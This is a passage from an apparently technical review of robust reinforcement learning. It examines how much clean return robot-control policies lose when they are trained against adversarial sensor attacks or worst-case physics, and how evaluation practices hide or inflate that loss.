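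RADIAL's original results were even better on two robots. Oikarinen and colleagues measured clean returns 36% above PPO's on Hopper and 44% above on Walker, but 15% below on HalfCheetah. These differences depend on the baseline. Their PPO policy scored only 5,566 on HalfCheetah, and RADIAL's loss would be 34% if measured against the 7,117 in the table above.

The attack used false readings that change the policy's action as much as possible, which is weaker than a trained adversary. On HalfCheetah with an attack budget of 0.075, half of what RADIAL was trained for, PPO's return was 5,179 and RADIAL's was 4,480, so RADIAL's protection lowered its return even under attack. At the full budget of 0.15, PPO's return fell to 1,484, while RADIAL's was 4,009. If attacks of that strength occur in 25% of episodes, RADIAL's advantage under attack offsets its loss on clean readings.

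Oikarinen and colleagues also trained policies on 200 levels of each of several video games and tested them on new levels. In CoinRun, RADIAL scored 14% less than PPO on the training levels, but the two scored about the same on the new ones (6.66 and 6.65). In Jumper, RADIAL scored 24% less on the training levels and 9% less on the new ones. Some of the return lost to robust training had evidently come from PPO overfitting to the training levels.

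Liang and colleagues describe WocaR-RL's clean returns on the four robots as competitive with those of other robust methods, but this doesn't compare them with PPO's. They compare WocaR-RL with an ordinary policy on Atari games, where the adversary alters pixels. In BankHeist, WocaR-RL scored 1,220 on clean images and the ordinary policy scored 1,308, a loss of 7% for WocaR-RL. Under the strongest attack, WocaR-RL scored 754 and the ordinary policy 102. In Pong, both reached the maximum score of 21 on clean images.

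### The 2026 evaluation

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests the three penalty-based methods much harder. It trained 2,328 adversaries of three types, with different hyperparameters, for each method and robot, and ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. Attacking one method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours.

They also replaced the fixed λ with one that adjusts during training. The user chooses the tolerance η, the percentage cap on the fall in return described earlier. After each batch of experience, the algorithm computes an approximate upper bound C on the fall. It then raises λ if C exceeds the tolerated fall Δ and lowers it otherwise:

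$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\bigr)$$

where ν is a step size. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial apply this rule to the penalties of SA-PPO and RADIAL. RaC-Mono, which is closest to WocaR-RL, instead requires that the attacked return never decrease from one update to the next. The table gives clean return, followed by the lowest return across the three types of attack.

| Policy | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
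|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |
| RaC-SA | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 4,983 / 4,802 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 |
| RADIAL with SA penalty | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 5,272 / 4,614 |
| RaC-Radial | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 4,786 / 4,397 |
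| RaC-Mono | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 | 5,335 / 4,670 |

Several policies with excellent clean returns have almost no protection against attack. WocaR-RL has the highest clean return on Walker, 6,403, but its return falls to 185 under attack. SA-PPO's return falls from 6,129 to 401. Neither is an example of robustness without a loss in clean performance.

The evaluation omits plain PPO, ATLA and Ant, so it doesn't measure clean loss directly. The highest clean return in the table is a reasonable substitute baseline. Relative to it, the policy with the best return under attack loses 26% on Hopper, 13% on Walker and 16% on HalfCheetah. Relative to the 2021 PPO returns, the same three policies would lose 17% on Hopper, gain 25% on Walker and lose 30% on HalfCheetah. This second comparison mixes different implementations and tuning, so I would use it only for the direction of the effect.

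Adjusting λ automatically had mixed results. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA beat SA-PPO both with and without attacks. On Walker, its clean return was 6% lower than SA-PPO's, but its return under attack rose from 401 to 3,866. On Hopper, its clean return was 36% lower, and its return under attack also fell slightly.

The user still has to choose the tolerance η, and the trained policies don't always stay within it. RaC-Radial's Hopper policy lost 43% of its return under attack with a tolerance of 20%, while RaC-SA's HalfCheetah policy lost only 4% with a tolerance of 50%. The algorithm controls an estimate of the loss that leaves out some terms. The researchers also capped λ, so it can't always rise far enough to enforce the limit.

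### Is the loss unavoidable?

Clean return falls when λ is large, which is the simplest evidence for an unavoidable trade-off. In the 2021 experiments, SA-PPO with λ = 1 had a clean return of 1,436 on Hopper, 55% below PPO. Liang and colleagues likewise describe the weight on attacked return as a setting that trades clean performance against robustness.

But a loss that grows with λ is caused by the penalty, and may be much larger than the loss robustness requires. On Hopper, no value of λ that Zhang and colleagues tried gave SA-PPO as high a return under attack as their best ATLA policy, whose clean return was 3,291. The policy with λ = 1 therefore had lower returns than the ATLA policy both with and without an attack, so its 55% loss was larger than protection requires.

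The mathematics behind the penalty also suggests that it is too cautious. By the corrected bound in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the fall under attack is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[D_{TV}\bigr]$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step in absolute value, γ is the discount factor on future rewards, and D_TV runs from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for ones that don't overlap. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 R_max times the average D_TV. The fall can never exceed 200 R_max anyway, so the bound is informative only when the average D_TV is below 1%. A policy may change its actions far more than that and lose little return, if the changes occur where they do no harm.

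A three-state example in the 2020 work provides a stronger argument. With clean readings, the best policy takes a particular action in each state. An adversary that shows it the wrong states can make every action wrong, leaving it with zero reward. A policy that acts at random ignores its readings, so the adversary can't affect it, and under attack it earns more than the best clean policy. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best under attack from every starting state.

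In the example, the adversary can make states that require different actions look alike. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assume that small errors rarely do this. If the best action is the same for every reading within the budget, the adversary can't make an optimal policy choose a worse one. They prove that under this assumption the policy that is optimal on clean readings is also optimal under attack, so the unavoidable loss is zero.

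Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of ordinary policies to how those policies are trained. Standard training keeps the *average* error in the estimated returns small, but an adversary can look for the readings where the error is large. Their method therefore trains policies to keep the largest error small, the "infinity-error" of their title.

The assumption is plausible for Atari, where a policy chooses among a few buttons and the right choice usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues' scores fit it well. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, RADIAL scored 1,349.5 in BankHeist both with and without attacks, while the ordinary policy scored 1,325.5 on clean images. WocaR-RL's results, with changes of up to 3/255 and a stronger attack, fit less well. It scored 7% below the ordinary policy on clean images, and the attack reduced its score from 1,220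 to 754, although imperfect training could also explain these results.

For robots the assumption can hold only approximately, because the best joint torque normally changes a little with every change in posture. Whether a small torque error matters depends on the robot and the budget. On HalfCheetah, the attack that Oikarinen and colleagues used reduced plain PPO's return by 1% at a budget of 0.0375, 7% at 0.075 and 73% at 0.15. On Walker, it reduced PPO's return by 46% at a budget of 0.0375, but RADIAL, which had a higher clean return, lost only 3%. PPO's weakness on Walker was therefore largely avoidable, at least against this attack.

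The 2026 scores are consistent with both views. On Walker, RaC-Radial beats WocaR-RL with the SA penalty by 785 points on clean readings and by 200 under attack, which means much of the latter's clean loss was unnecessary. But no policy in the evaluation has both the best clean return and the best attacked return on any robot. On Hopper, switching from SA-PPO to RaC-Radial lowers clean return by 938 points and raises attacked return by 359, so it improves average return only if adversaries attack more than 72% of episodes. Better training might still remove this tradeoff, since none of these policies is known to be optimal.

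In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies because a single policy may have to compromise. The policies are non-dominated, meaning that none is at least as good as another against every attack and better against some. During use, an algorithm chooses among them based on observed rewards, so it can favour a policy with high clean return when the readings are clean. They keep the set small because they show that such adaptation is inherently hard over a continuous range of policies.

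Based on the 2026 Walker scores, a perfect switch between WocaR-RL and RaC-Radial would score 6,403 on clean readings by using WocaR-RL and 4,644 under attack by using RaC-Radial. It would lose nothing on clean readings relative to either policy. If it chose the wrong policy in a tenth of episodes, the averages would drop to about 6,321 and 4,198. A wrong choice under attack loses over five times as much score as one on clean readings, and could make a physical robot fall.

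Switching also requires that the robot can measure its rewards during use and run enough episodes under similar conditions to learn from them. An adversary that waits until the robot has settled on the fragile policy could do a lot of damage before the attack shows up in the rewards.

A policy with memory can react sooner because it can compare each reading with earlier ones. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary that repeatedly drove an ordinary policy into a trap. They then computed a controller with eight memory states for the same adversary, and it earned close to the maximum reward. However, that adversary was fixed, and one that adapted to the new controller might have found another weakness.

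## Which evaluation practices hide or inflate the cost of robustness?

Calculating a nominal loss requires the returns of both a nominal policy and a robust policy under the nominal model. Many of the experiments described so far lack one of these numbers. Even when researchers publish both, the policies may differ in training time, tuning or luck as well as in robustness. Some common practices make the loss from robustness look smaller than it is, and others make it look larger.

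### Leaving out the nominal model or the nominal policy

The uniform grid that Zouitine and colleagues used in RRLS weights all conditions equally, so those close to the reference values carry little weight. HalfCheetah's reference friction lies near the bottom of its range, and its reference torso mass, 6.36, lies near the top of a range of 0.1 to 7.0. Only about 0.24% of its uncertainty set has friction, torso mass and thigh mass all within 20% of their reference values. For Ant, whose front legs have reference masses of 0.04 and 0.06 in ranges that extend to 3.0, the corresponding share is about two in a million.

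A policy could therefore perform terribly near the reference values without visibly lowering its average. This favours robust methods over TD3, which trained only under the reference physics and whose good performance there barely counts. Zouitine and colleagues conclude that M2TD3 preserves the average score while optimising the worst case. That holds on the grid, but M2TD3 may still have a much lower return than TD3 on the reference robot. Grid averages and reference returns can differ widely. On Hopper, NR-MDP averages 340 over the grid but 3,140 with the reference body and floor, even while its adversary interferes with the motors. Adding the reference conditions as one more test would take five extra episodes per policy.

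Other researchers publish nominal returns for robust policies but not for the nominal policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, compared six defences against corrupted sensor readings, including their own method, Advis, which estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes from ordinary training. On Hopper with clean readings, Advis had a return of 2,600 and SA-PPO had 3,555. They also trained plain PPO, and report that this took 1.18 hours on HalfCheetah, but their main table of returns has no row for it. Readers therefore can't tell from it how much return either method gives up compared with PPO.

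### Scaling scores to a robust method

In their main tables, Zouitine and colleagues replace each method's return v with a relative score:

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}} \rvert}$$

NR-MDP's raw return is 7.5% below TD3's on HumanoidStandup and 54% below it on Hopper, but its average normalized scores are nearly the same, at −0.83 and −0.85. The normalized score measures the difference from TD3's return in units of M2TD3's lead over TD3, so TD3 always scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 wherever it beats TD3. NR-MDP's two scores are similar because that lead is also much larger on Hopper, where it is 63% of TD3's return, than on HumanoidStandup, where it is 9%.

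Averaging the scores over several robots further obscures the losses. RARL's raw return on HalfCheetah is 91% below TD3's, but gains on Ant and HumanoidStandup partly offset this, so its average score across the five robots is only −0.3. A score of 1 can also make a poor result look good. M2TD3 scores 1 in Hopper's worst case with a raw return of 274, less than a tenth of what Foffano and colleagues measured for PPO under nominal physics.

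The scaling can therefore make a loss look larger or smaller, depending on how well M2TD3 performs. Zouitine and colleagues publish the raw returns in an appendix, which readers need to convert the scores into percentage losses.

A fixed scale avoids this problem. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues choose two reference returns for each task, assign them scores of 0 and 100, and use that scale for every method. On Hopper the references are −20 and 3,234, so one point always equals about 32.5 units of return. On LunarLander, the lower reference is the return of a random policy, and the upper one is the nominal return of IQL, an ordinary algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. A robust method that scored 90 there under nominal conditions would have given up a tenth of IQL's lead over the random policy.

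### Comparing robust methods with a mixed group of ordinary ones

In the largest comparison of robust and standard methods so far, the choice of baseline changes the result. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms, 6 standard and 14 robust, on simulated locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Some were online algorithms, which learn by acting in the simulator, and others were offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed dataset of about a million steps. The team trained each algorithm with five random seeds, then froze the policies and ran each for 20 episodes per test condition. Each of the 220 conditions, half for online and half for offline algorithms, changes one factor, such as gravity or motor strength, at one of four levels of severity.

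The robust methods outscored the standard ones at every level, by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest and 5.1 at the strongest. These averages don't show whether robustness lowers nominal performance, because all 220 conditions are perturbed. Chen and colleagues also ran the policies under nominal conditions but left those runs out of the headline averages. The mildest level is a poor substitute for them because, although it changes gravity by only 10% for the walking robots, it cuts motor strength to 40% of normal for the FetchReach robot arm.

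The robust methods' lead over ordinary methods halves as conditions get worse, whereas it should grow if robust methods gave up nominal return for protection. One possible reason for the decline is that extreme conditions defeat almost every policy, which pushes all scores together. Another is that much of the lead has little to do with protection, because many of the robust methods build on strong ordinary algorithms.

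Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing robust methods with their own base algorithms, such as domain randomization built on SAC, a standard online algorithm, with plain SAC. The table shows both versions of the gain, in points, with a 95% interval for the second. Four of the fourteen robust methods have no matching base algorithm in the experiment, so they are included only in the first version.

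| Type of robust method | Gain over all six standard algorithms | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +9.5 | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 of 3 |
| Online, changes the training environment | +9.6 | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 of 3 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | +2.9 | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 of 3 |
| Offline, changes the data | +7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 of 2 |
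| Offline, generates possible futures | +9.8 | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 of 3 |

The last row is the cleanest comparison because its three generative methods, which learn to predict what could happen next and train on the predictions, all build on IQL. Their gain is 9.8 points over the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 over IQL, which implies that IQL alone is about 7.3 points better than that average. Roughly three quarters of the apparent benefit of robustness therefore comes from choosing IQL.

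The figure for methods that change the data falls from +7.6 to −0.1, but the first number averages RSC-IQL and RAMBO, while the second covers only RSC-IQL. Since RSC-IQL also builds on IQL, its lead over the standard group should be about 7.2 points, nearly the same as the pair's average. Dropping RAMBO therefore explains very little of the fall.

A larger share of the standard algorithms (four of six) than of the robust ones (eight of fourteen) learn offline. If online learning generally gives higher scores, this difference alone raises the robust average.

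Even the comparison with the base algorithm is somewhat unequal, because some robust methods trained for longer. Extra training can raise a robust policy's return and make its nominal loss look smaller. ATLA and its variant with memory, two of the three methods behind the +5.5 in the first row, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets from Zhang and colleagues' original ATLA experiments, so the small clean losses of ATLA with memory in those experiments also came after two and a half times as much training as PPO had. Among the offline methods, RORL received 3 million updates on some tasks and RAMBO 2 million, while most others received 1 million.

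Equal training time can bias the result the other way, because training may stop before a slow method has finished learning. Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps and left out ACoE, which hadn't converged by then. A fair budget also depends on the base algorithm. PPO needs more steps than SAC but takes less time per step. On Walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

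Chen and colleagues compared five methods for the G1 humanoid more evenly. All five built on PPO and used about 147 million training interactions, so they did not differ in base algorithm or amount of experience, although this setup still favours methods that learn quickly.

### Weak attacks and familiar disturbances

Attack strength affects the measured benefit of protection, and so how often attacks must occur to justify the nominal loss, but it doesn't change the nominal loss itself. If an attack works well on the nominal policy and badly on the robust one only because nobody adapted it to the robust policy, the benefit will look too large and the required attack frequency too low.

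Andam and colleagues used three types of learned attack, with hundreds of versions of each. PA-ATLA is a variant of ATLA whose adversary first picks a harmful action and then looks for a false reading that triggers it. PA-ATLA's clean return on Walker was 5,781. The strongest of 600 adversaries trained by reinforcement learning reduced this to 4,701, a fall of 19%. Another attack, which learns to estimate future return and chooses readings that lead to bad actions, reduced it to 1,624, a fall of 72%. Advis did worse against the first attack, which left it with 2,155, than against the second, which left it with 3,190. Testing with only one of these attacks would therefore badly overrate one of the two policies.

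The settings of an attack matter as much as its type. Andam and colleagues trained one type of attack with 432 different settings against each of six defences. The most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little from one defence to another. Settings tuned against ordinary PPO or an older defence may therefore do little harm to a new one. Earlier studies used far fewer attackers, for example 30, 50 or 216. When Andam and colleagues tried random samples of 7 to 56 settings against PA-ATLA, no sample contained an attack as strong as the best one from their full search.

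*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes about seventy attacker training runs per agent, with the same effort for every method, and uses the worst score. This is fair in terms of effort, but it doesn't guarantee equally strong attacks, since good attack settings may be easier to find for one defence than for another.

Simpler attacks can also be too weak if they search only once. Projected gradient descent starts from a random false reading and changes it step by step to do more damage, so an unlucky start can produce a weak attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), on robots that plan routes around each other, includes a second test that uses five starts per episode and keeps the lowest success rate. Its main table uses a single start so that the results can be compared with earlier work.

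A stronger set of attacks can change how we judge a method. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah, ATLA without memory had a return of 5,417 when clean and 2,170 under attack. The version that Andam and colleagues trained had almost the same clean return, 5,401, but only 343 under a larger set of attacks. The attack frequency at which ATLA breaks even with Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy therefore rises from 38% to 63%. This comparison is rough because the newer ATLA policy had less training and the larger set of attacks might also have lowered PPO's return.

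Averaging over attackers creates a similar bias, because a real adversary would use the attacks that work. In one of Andam and colleagues' comparisons, an agent that some attacks defeated completely ranked first by both mean and median, above another agent that avoided such failures.

Tests can also be too easy because the policy was trained on them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust at that strength, but much less so against considerably weaker or stronger attacks. A test at the training strength would show these agents at their best. Because they are weaker against milder attacks, they may also perform worse in nominal conditions, where the attack strength is zero.

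Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbances present in both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. Ordinary PPO's return on HalfCheetah fell faster when the disturbance was new to it. They tested the robust methods only with disturbances also present in training, so the results don't show how those methods handle new ones. In RobustRLlib, domain randomization with SAC trained on gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, and the mildest gravity tests use the two limits of that range.

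Each of the 220 conditions in RobustRLlib also changes only one thing. In a separate experiment on Hopper, Chen and colleagues combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noise and delayed actions. They tested the library's strongest online and offline robust methods. Both fell below half of their nominal scores and did worse than under any single change. How well a method handles single disturbances may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles several at once.

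### Few training runs, and selected ones

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies with very different returns. In RRLS, M2TD3's average return on Walker was 300 points (6.5%) lower than that of domain randomization. Even with ten runs per method, the standard error of this difference is about 314 points, so it could easily be chance. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 44 runs per method for a difference of this size to reach two standard errors. With three runs per method, the number that Andam and colleagues used, the loss would have to be about 25% to reach that threshold, so a policy could give up a fifth of its return without the experiment showing a significant loss.

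Worst-case results tend to vary more between training runs than averages do. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, three training runs of the main method had average success rates of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6% under attack. In the worst test condition, the rates were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. A single run would have given a reliable average, but its worst-case result could have been off by more than ten percentage points.

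To limit testing, some researchers train many policies and test only the median one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses the median of eight training runs. This is better than choosing the best run, but three of the eight runs could fail completely without affecting the result. For a team that can train only once, the risk of a failed run is one of the method's drawbacks.

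Choosing the best checkpoint, or saved version of a policy, inflates the reported return. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true return of 3,000 and measurement error has a standard deviation of 200. The highest measured return will be about 3,300 on average. If only the robust method is scored this way, the inflation can hide a real loss of 10%. RobustRLlib used the best checkpoint for RFQI, as in RFQI's original version, but the last checkpoint for the other methods.

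Researchers may also make the nominal loss look larger when they select policies for robustness. Andam and colleagues discarded settings with poor clean returns, tested the rest against attacks, and published the policy that did best under attack. Another setting might have given up less clean return for slightly weaker protection, which would matter to a buyer who expects few attacks.

The summary statistic also affects this choice. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers tried several tolerances for the fall in return under attack. On Walker, under one type of attack, RaC-SA had a return of 4,858 with a 10% tolerance and 4,564 with a 20% tolerance. The standard deviation between episodes was 1,823 with the first tolerance and 165 with the second. They published the first policy, which has a 6% higher return, but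 many owners would prefer the second because it is far more consistent.

These returns are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. This keeps a few odd results from distorting the average, but it is a strange choice for measuring robustness, because a robot that falls in a fifth of its episodes can look almost as good as one that never falls. The clean returns are interquartile means too, so they can also hide failures under nominal conditions.

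### Uneven tuning

A badly tuned nominal policy hides the performance lost to robustness. A robust policy can beat such a baseline, as may have happened in Satheesh and colleagues' Hopper experiments, and still perform far worse than a well-trained nominal policy.

RobustRLlib has a milder version of this problem. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for PPO on every task, but for RARL built on PPO, they adjusted the adversary's strength, its warm-up period and the balance of updates to the task. On FetchReach, they also gave SAC with domain randomization a higher learning rate than plain SAC and put less weight on distant rewards. These settings may suit a 50-step task even without randomization, so some of the gain over the base algorithm could come from tuning.

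Poor tuning of a robust method makes the performance loss from robustness look larger than it is. Zouitine and colleagues give default settings for TD3 and M2TD3 but don't describe any search for good RARL settings. RARL's 62% loss on Hopper may therefore be due more to that particular setup than to training against an adversary.

The choice of one setting can determine whether a method appears to work. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that RaC-Radial's return under attack on HalfCheetah was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. Testing only the strictest tolerance would have suggested that the method offers little protection.

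The same name may also refer to different versions of a method. The 2026 evaluations removed WocaR-RL's smoothness penalty to measure each component's effect separately. Without it, the method lost its entire return under attack on HalfCheetah. With a standard smoothness penalty, it kept 92% of its return. The first result helps explain the components, but it would be unfair to judge the original method by it.

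Published code may also contain errors. Andam and colleagues found that the published code for SA-PPO incorrectly implemented one of its procedures for finding harmful readings, and that later projects had copied the error. They also found that the published WocaR-RL code lacked the weights that should strengthen its penalty in dangerous states. Some older results therefore come from a different method than the one described in the paper, and it is hard to tell whether such errors raised or lowered the reported losses.

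Thorough tuning against strong attacks takes more computation than many laboratories can manage. The attacks on eight methods and three robots in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* took about 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on one CPU, not counting the search for good training settings. Measuring a nominal loss takes much less computation because it requires no attacks.

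### What a paper needs to report

A paper should at least report the raw returns of the robust policy and a nominal policy on each task, both under the nominal model. If it uses normalised scores, it should also give the returns that correspond to 0 and 100. The nominal policy should use the same base algorithm and network as the robust one, with equal training and tuning, and the paper should state any differences.

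Readers also need the number of training runs and each run's return, or at least the mean and standard deviation, to judge whether a loss could be chance. Researchers should choose settings, runs and checkpoints by the same rule for both policies, and the paper should explain that rule. To calculate a break-even frequency, readers also need both policies' returns under each disturbance, with attacks tuned separately against each policy.

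Software can automate part of this. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library for testing policies with corrupted observations, includes an example command that runs a defended policy on LunarLander with three seeds and attack strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The run at strength 0 gives the defended policy's nominal return. Running the same command without the defence would give the nominal policy's return, and the difference between the two returns at strength 0 is the nominal loss.

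## Why does training for the worst case cost return?

A robust policy can lose return under nominal conditions because protection requires it, or because the training went badly. Let π* be the best policy for the uncertainty set that the designer has in mind, π̃ the best policy for the set that the algorithm actually uses, and π_rob the policy that comes out of training. With every return measured on the nominal model, the nominal loss is a sum of three differences:

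$$L = \bigl[J(\pi_{\text{nom}}) - J(\pi^*)\bigr] + \bigl[J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{rob}})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the loss due to the objective, which better algorithms can't remove. The second appears when the algorithm assumes a stronger adversary than the designer wants to guard against. The third is the loss due to training. The last two can be negative because the max-min objective gives no special weight to nominal return.

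For simulated robots, π* and π̃ are unknown, so researchers can't compute the brackets directly. But they can change one part of the training at a time and measure how much of the lost return each change recovers.

### An adversary stronger than nature

A real pendulum has the same mass throughout its swing. But *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) explains that many robust methods train controllers for a pendulum that is heavy at the bottom and light at the top. They do so because it makes the computation manageable.

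An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, so that no choice restricts another:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, also covers a weaker form called s-rectangularity, which keeps the states independent but can link the choices for different actions in the same state. Both forms guarantee that some optimal robust policy depends only on the current state. With full rectangularity, the robust Bellman update finds the value of each state:

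$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_n(s') \Bigr]$$

The algorithm starts from a guess V₀. For each state and action, it finds the transition probabilities that give the lowest expected value, then picks the action in each state for which this value is highest. It repeats the update until the values settle. Without rectangularity, the worst-case probabilities in one state depend on those in all the others, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general.

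Under rectangularity and other idealised assumptions, an adversary that can change its choices over time does no more damage than a fixed one, because it can keep making the same worst choice for each state. A rectangular adversary is more powerful than one that must use the same physics in every state. If a single mass and a single length describe the whole pendulum, the adversary can give different states different physics only by changing those values mid-swing.

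*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. Suppose a journey needs one successful message over each channel, each channel's reliability is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the two reliabilities are known to add up to 1.5. The journey then succeeds at least 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9). A rectangular adversary ignores the known sum and can set both reliabilities to 0.6, which lowers the worst case to 36%. If another route succeeds 45% of the time, the rectangular planner takes it. If both reliabilities are really 0.75, the first route would have succeeded 56% of the time, so the planner has given up a fifth of its success rate to guard against an impossible case.

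Schnitzer and colleagues tested a partial remedy on six families of problems, the largest with about 1.7 million states. The usual method estimates a separate interval for every transition probability. Theirs first uses the known links between transitions to discard parameter values that conflict with any of the data. It gave substantially tighter estimates from the same 100,000 simulated trajectories. But the final sets are still rectangular, and in the example above they would still give 36%. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same compromise, in which non-rectangular sets are less conservative but the guarantees for learning with them are weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) drops rectangularity for uncertain rewards and links the adversary's changes across states.

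For simulated robots, Zouitine and colleagues limited how fast the physics can change. They put the uncertain masses and friction into a vector ψ, scaled each to run from 0 to 1, and let the adversary change the vector by at most L per step:

$$V_{n+1}(s,\psi) = \max_a \min_{\|b\| \le L} \mathbb{E}\bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma\, V_n(s', \psi + b) \bigr]$$

With L = 0.001 and 1,000 steps per episode, the adversary needs a whole episode to move one parameter across its range, whereas the adversary in M2TD3 can do so in a single step.

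They trained three time-constrained versions of M2TD3. The vanilla policy receives only the robot's state, the stacked policy also receives the previous state and action, and the oracle policy receives ψ itself. They also trained an oracle version of ordinary M2TD3. The table gives average return over the RRLS grid, where ψ stays fixed during each episode, followed by worst-case return. Each figure is the mean of ten training runs.

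| Policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
| M2TD3, oracle | 5,958 / 2,371 | 4,930 / 320 | 1,250 / 267 | 118,274 / 93,124 | 4,616 / 737 |
| Time-constrained, vanilla | 7,367 / −271 | 8,468 / 3,287 | 2,757 / 333 | 130,305 / 73,428 | 5,071 / 2,604 |
| Time-constrained, stacked | 6,913 / −243 | 8,584 / 3,467 | 3,124 / 289 | 88,040 / 58,515 | 5,810 / 2,476 |
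| Time-constrained, oracle | 7,740 / 121 | 9,537 / 4,273 | 3,282 / 169 | 119,737 / 58,687 | 5,443 / 711 |

Slowing the adversary raised the vanilla policy's average return on every robot, from 18% on Walker to 131% on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, worst-case return also rose, by 62%, so the fast adversary had lowered return there without adding protection. On Ant, slowing the adversary removed the protection completely. The worst-case differences on the other three robots are small compared with the spread between runs.

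Ant probably lost its worst-case protection because an adversary this slow does little harm. When a slow adversary attacked the finished M2TD3 policy on Ant, the policy's return was 5,622, slightly above its average on the grid. RARL with the same speed limit had average returns within 8% of domain randomization's on all five robots. Time-constrained M2TD3 did clearly better than domain randomization on HalfCheetah and Hopper, perhaps because its critic receives the physical parameters during training. Time-constrained M2TD3 also uses a simpler adversary network than the original M2TD3, so the speed limit may not explain all of its improvement over the original.

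Preparing for sudden jumps can even lower return when conditions drift. In one test, Hopper's masses and friction moved steadily from a random starting point to a corner of the uncertainty set. M2TD3's return was 970, compared with 1,722 for ordinary TD3 and 2,228 for the vanilla time-constrained policy.

### A policy that cannot tell which conditions it is in

A policy with the information that conditions are nominal and will remain so could act exactly like the nominal policy and lose no return. Without this information, a policy needs one way of walking that works for both light and heavy bodies. The difference between the oracle and vanilla versions estimates how much return a policy loses by lacking this information.

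With the slow adversary, the oracle's average return was 5% higher on Ant, 7% on Walker, 13% on HalfCheetah and 19% on Hopper. On HumanoidStandup it was 8% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

A policy can recover some of this knowledge from experience, since a heavier leg responds less to the same torque. On Hopper, giving the policy one earlier state and action closed 70% of the gap between the vanilla and oracle policies. On HalfCheetah it closed only 11%, and on Ant the policy with this added input did worse than the vanilla one. Legged robots that identify their conditions while walking use longer histories.

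The four M2TD3 versions without stacking also show roughly how much of the loss comes from the adversary's speed and how much from not knowing the parameters. Average return on Ant is 2,162 points higher for the time-constrained oracle than for ordinary M2TD3. Slowing the adversary accounts for about 82% of that difference, and knowing the parameters accounts for the rest. The slower adversary accounts for 81% to 83% of the difference on HalfCheetah, 67% to 73% on Walker and 75% to 97% on Hopper, depending on which change is counted first.

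The order matters most on Hopper, where giving the policy the parameters adds only 56 points while the adversary is fast, but 525 once it is slow. Information about the current mass is of little use to a policy if the mass may be different a moment later.

These shares apply to average return over very wide ranges of masses and friction, so the shares of nominal loss could differ. Training problems also affect the shares. On Walker, the time-constrained oracle's worst-case return was 711, against 2,604 for the vanilla version. The objective is unlikely to have caused that drop, because a policy can always ignore extra information.

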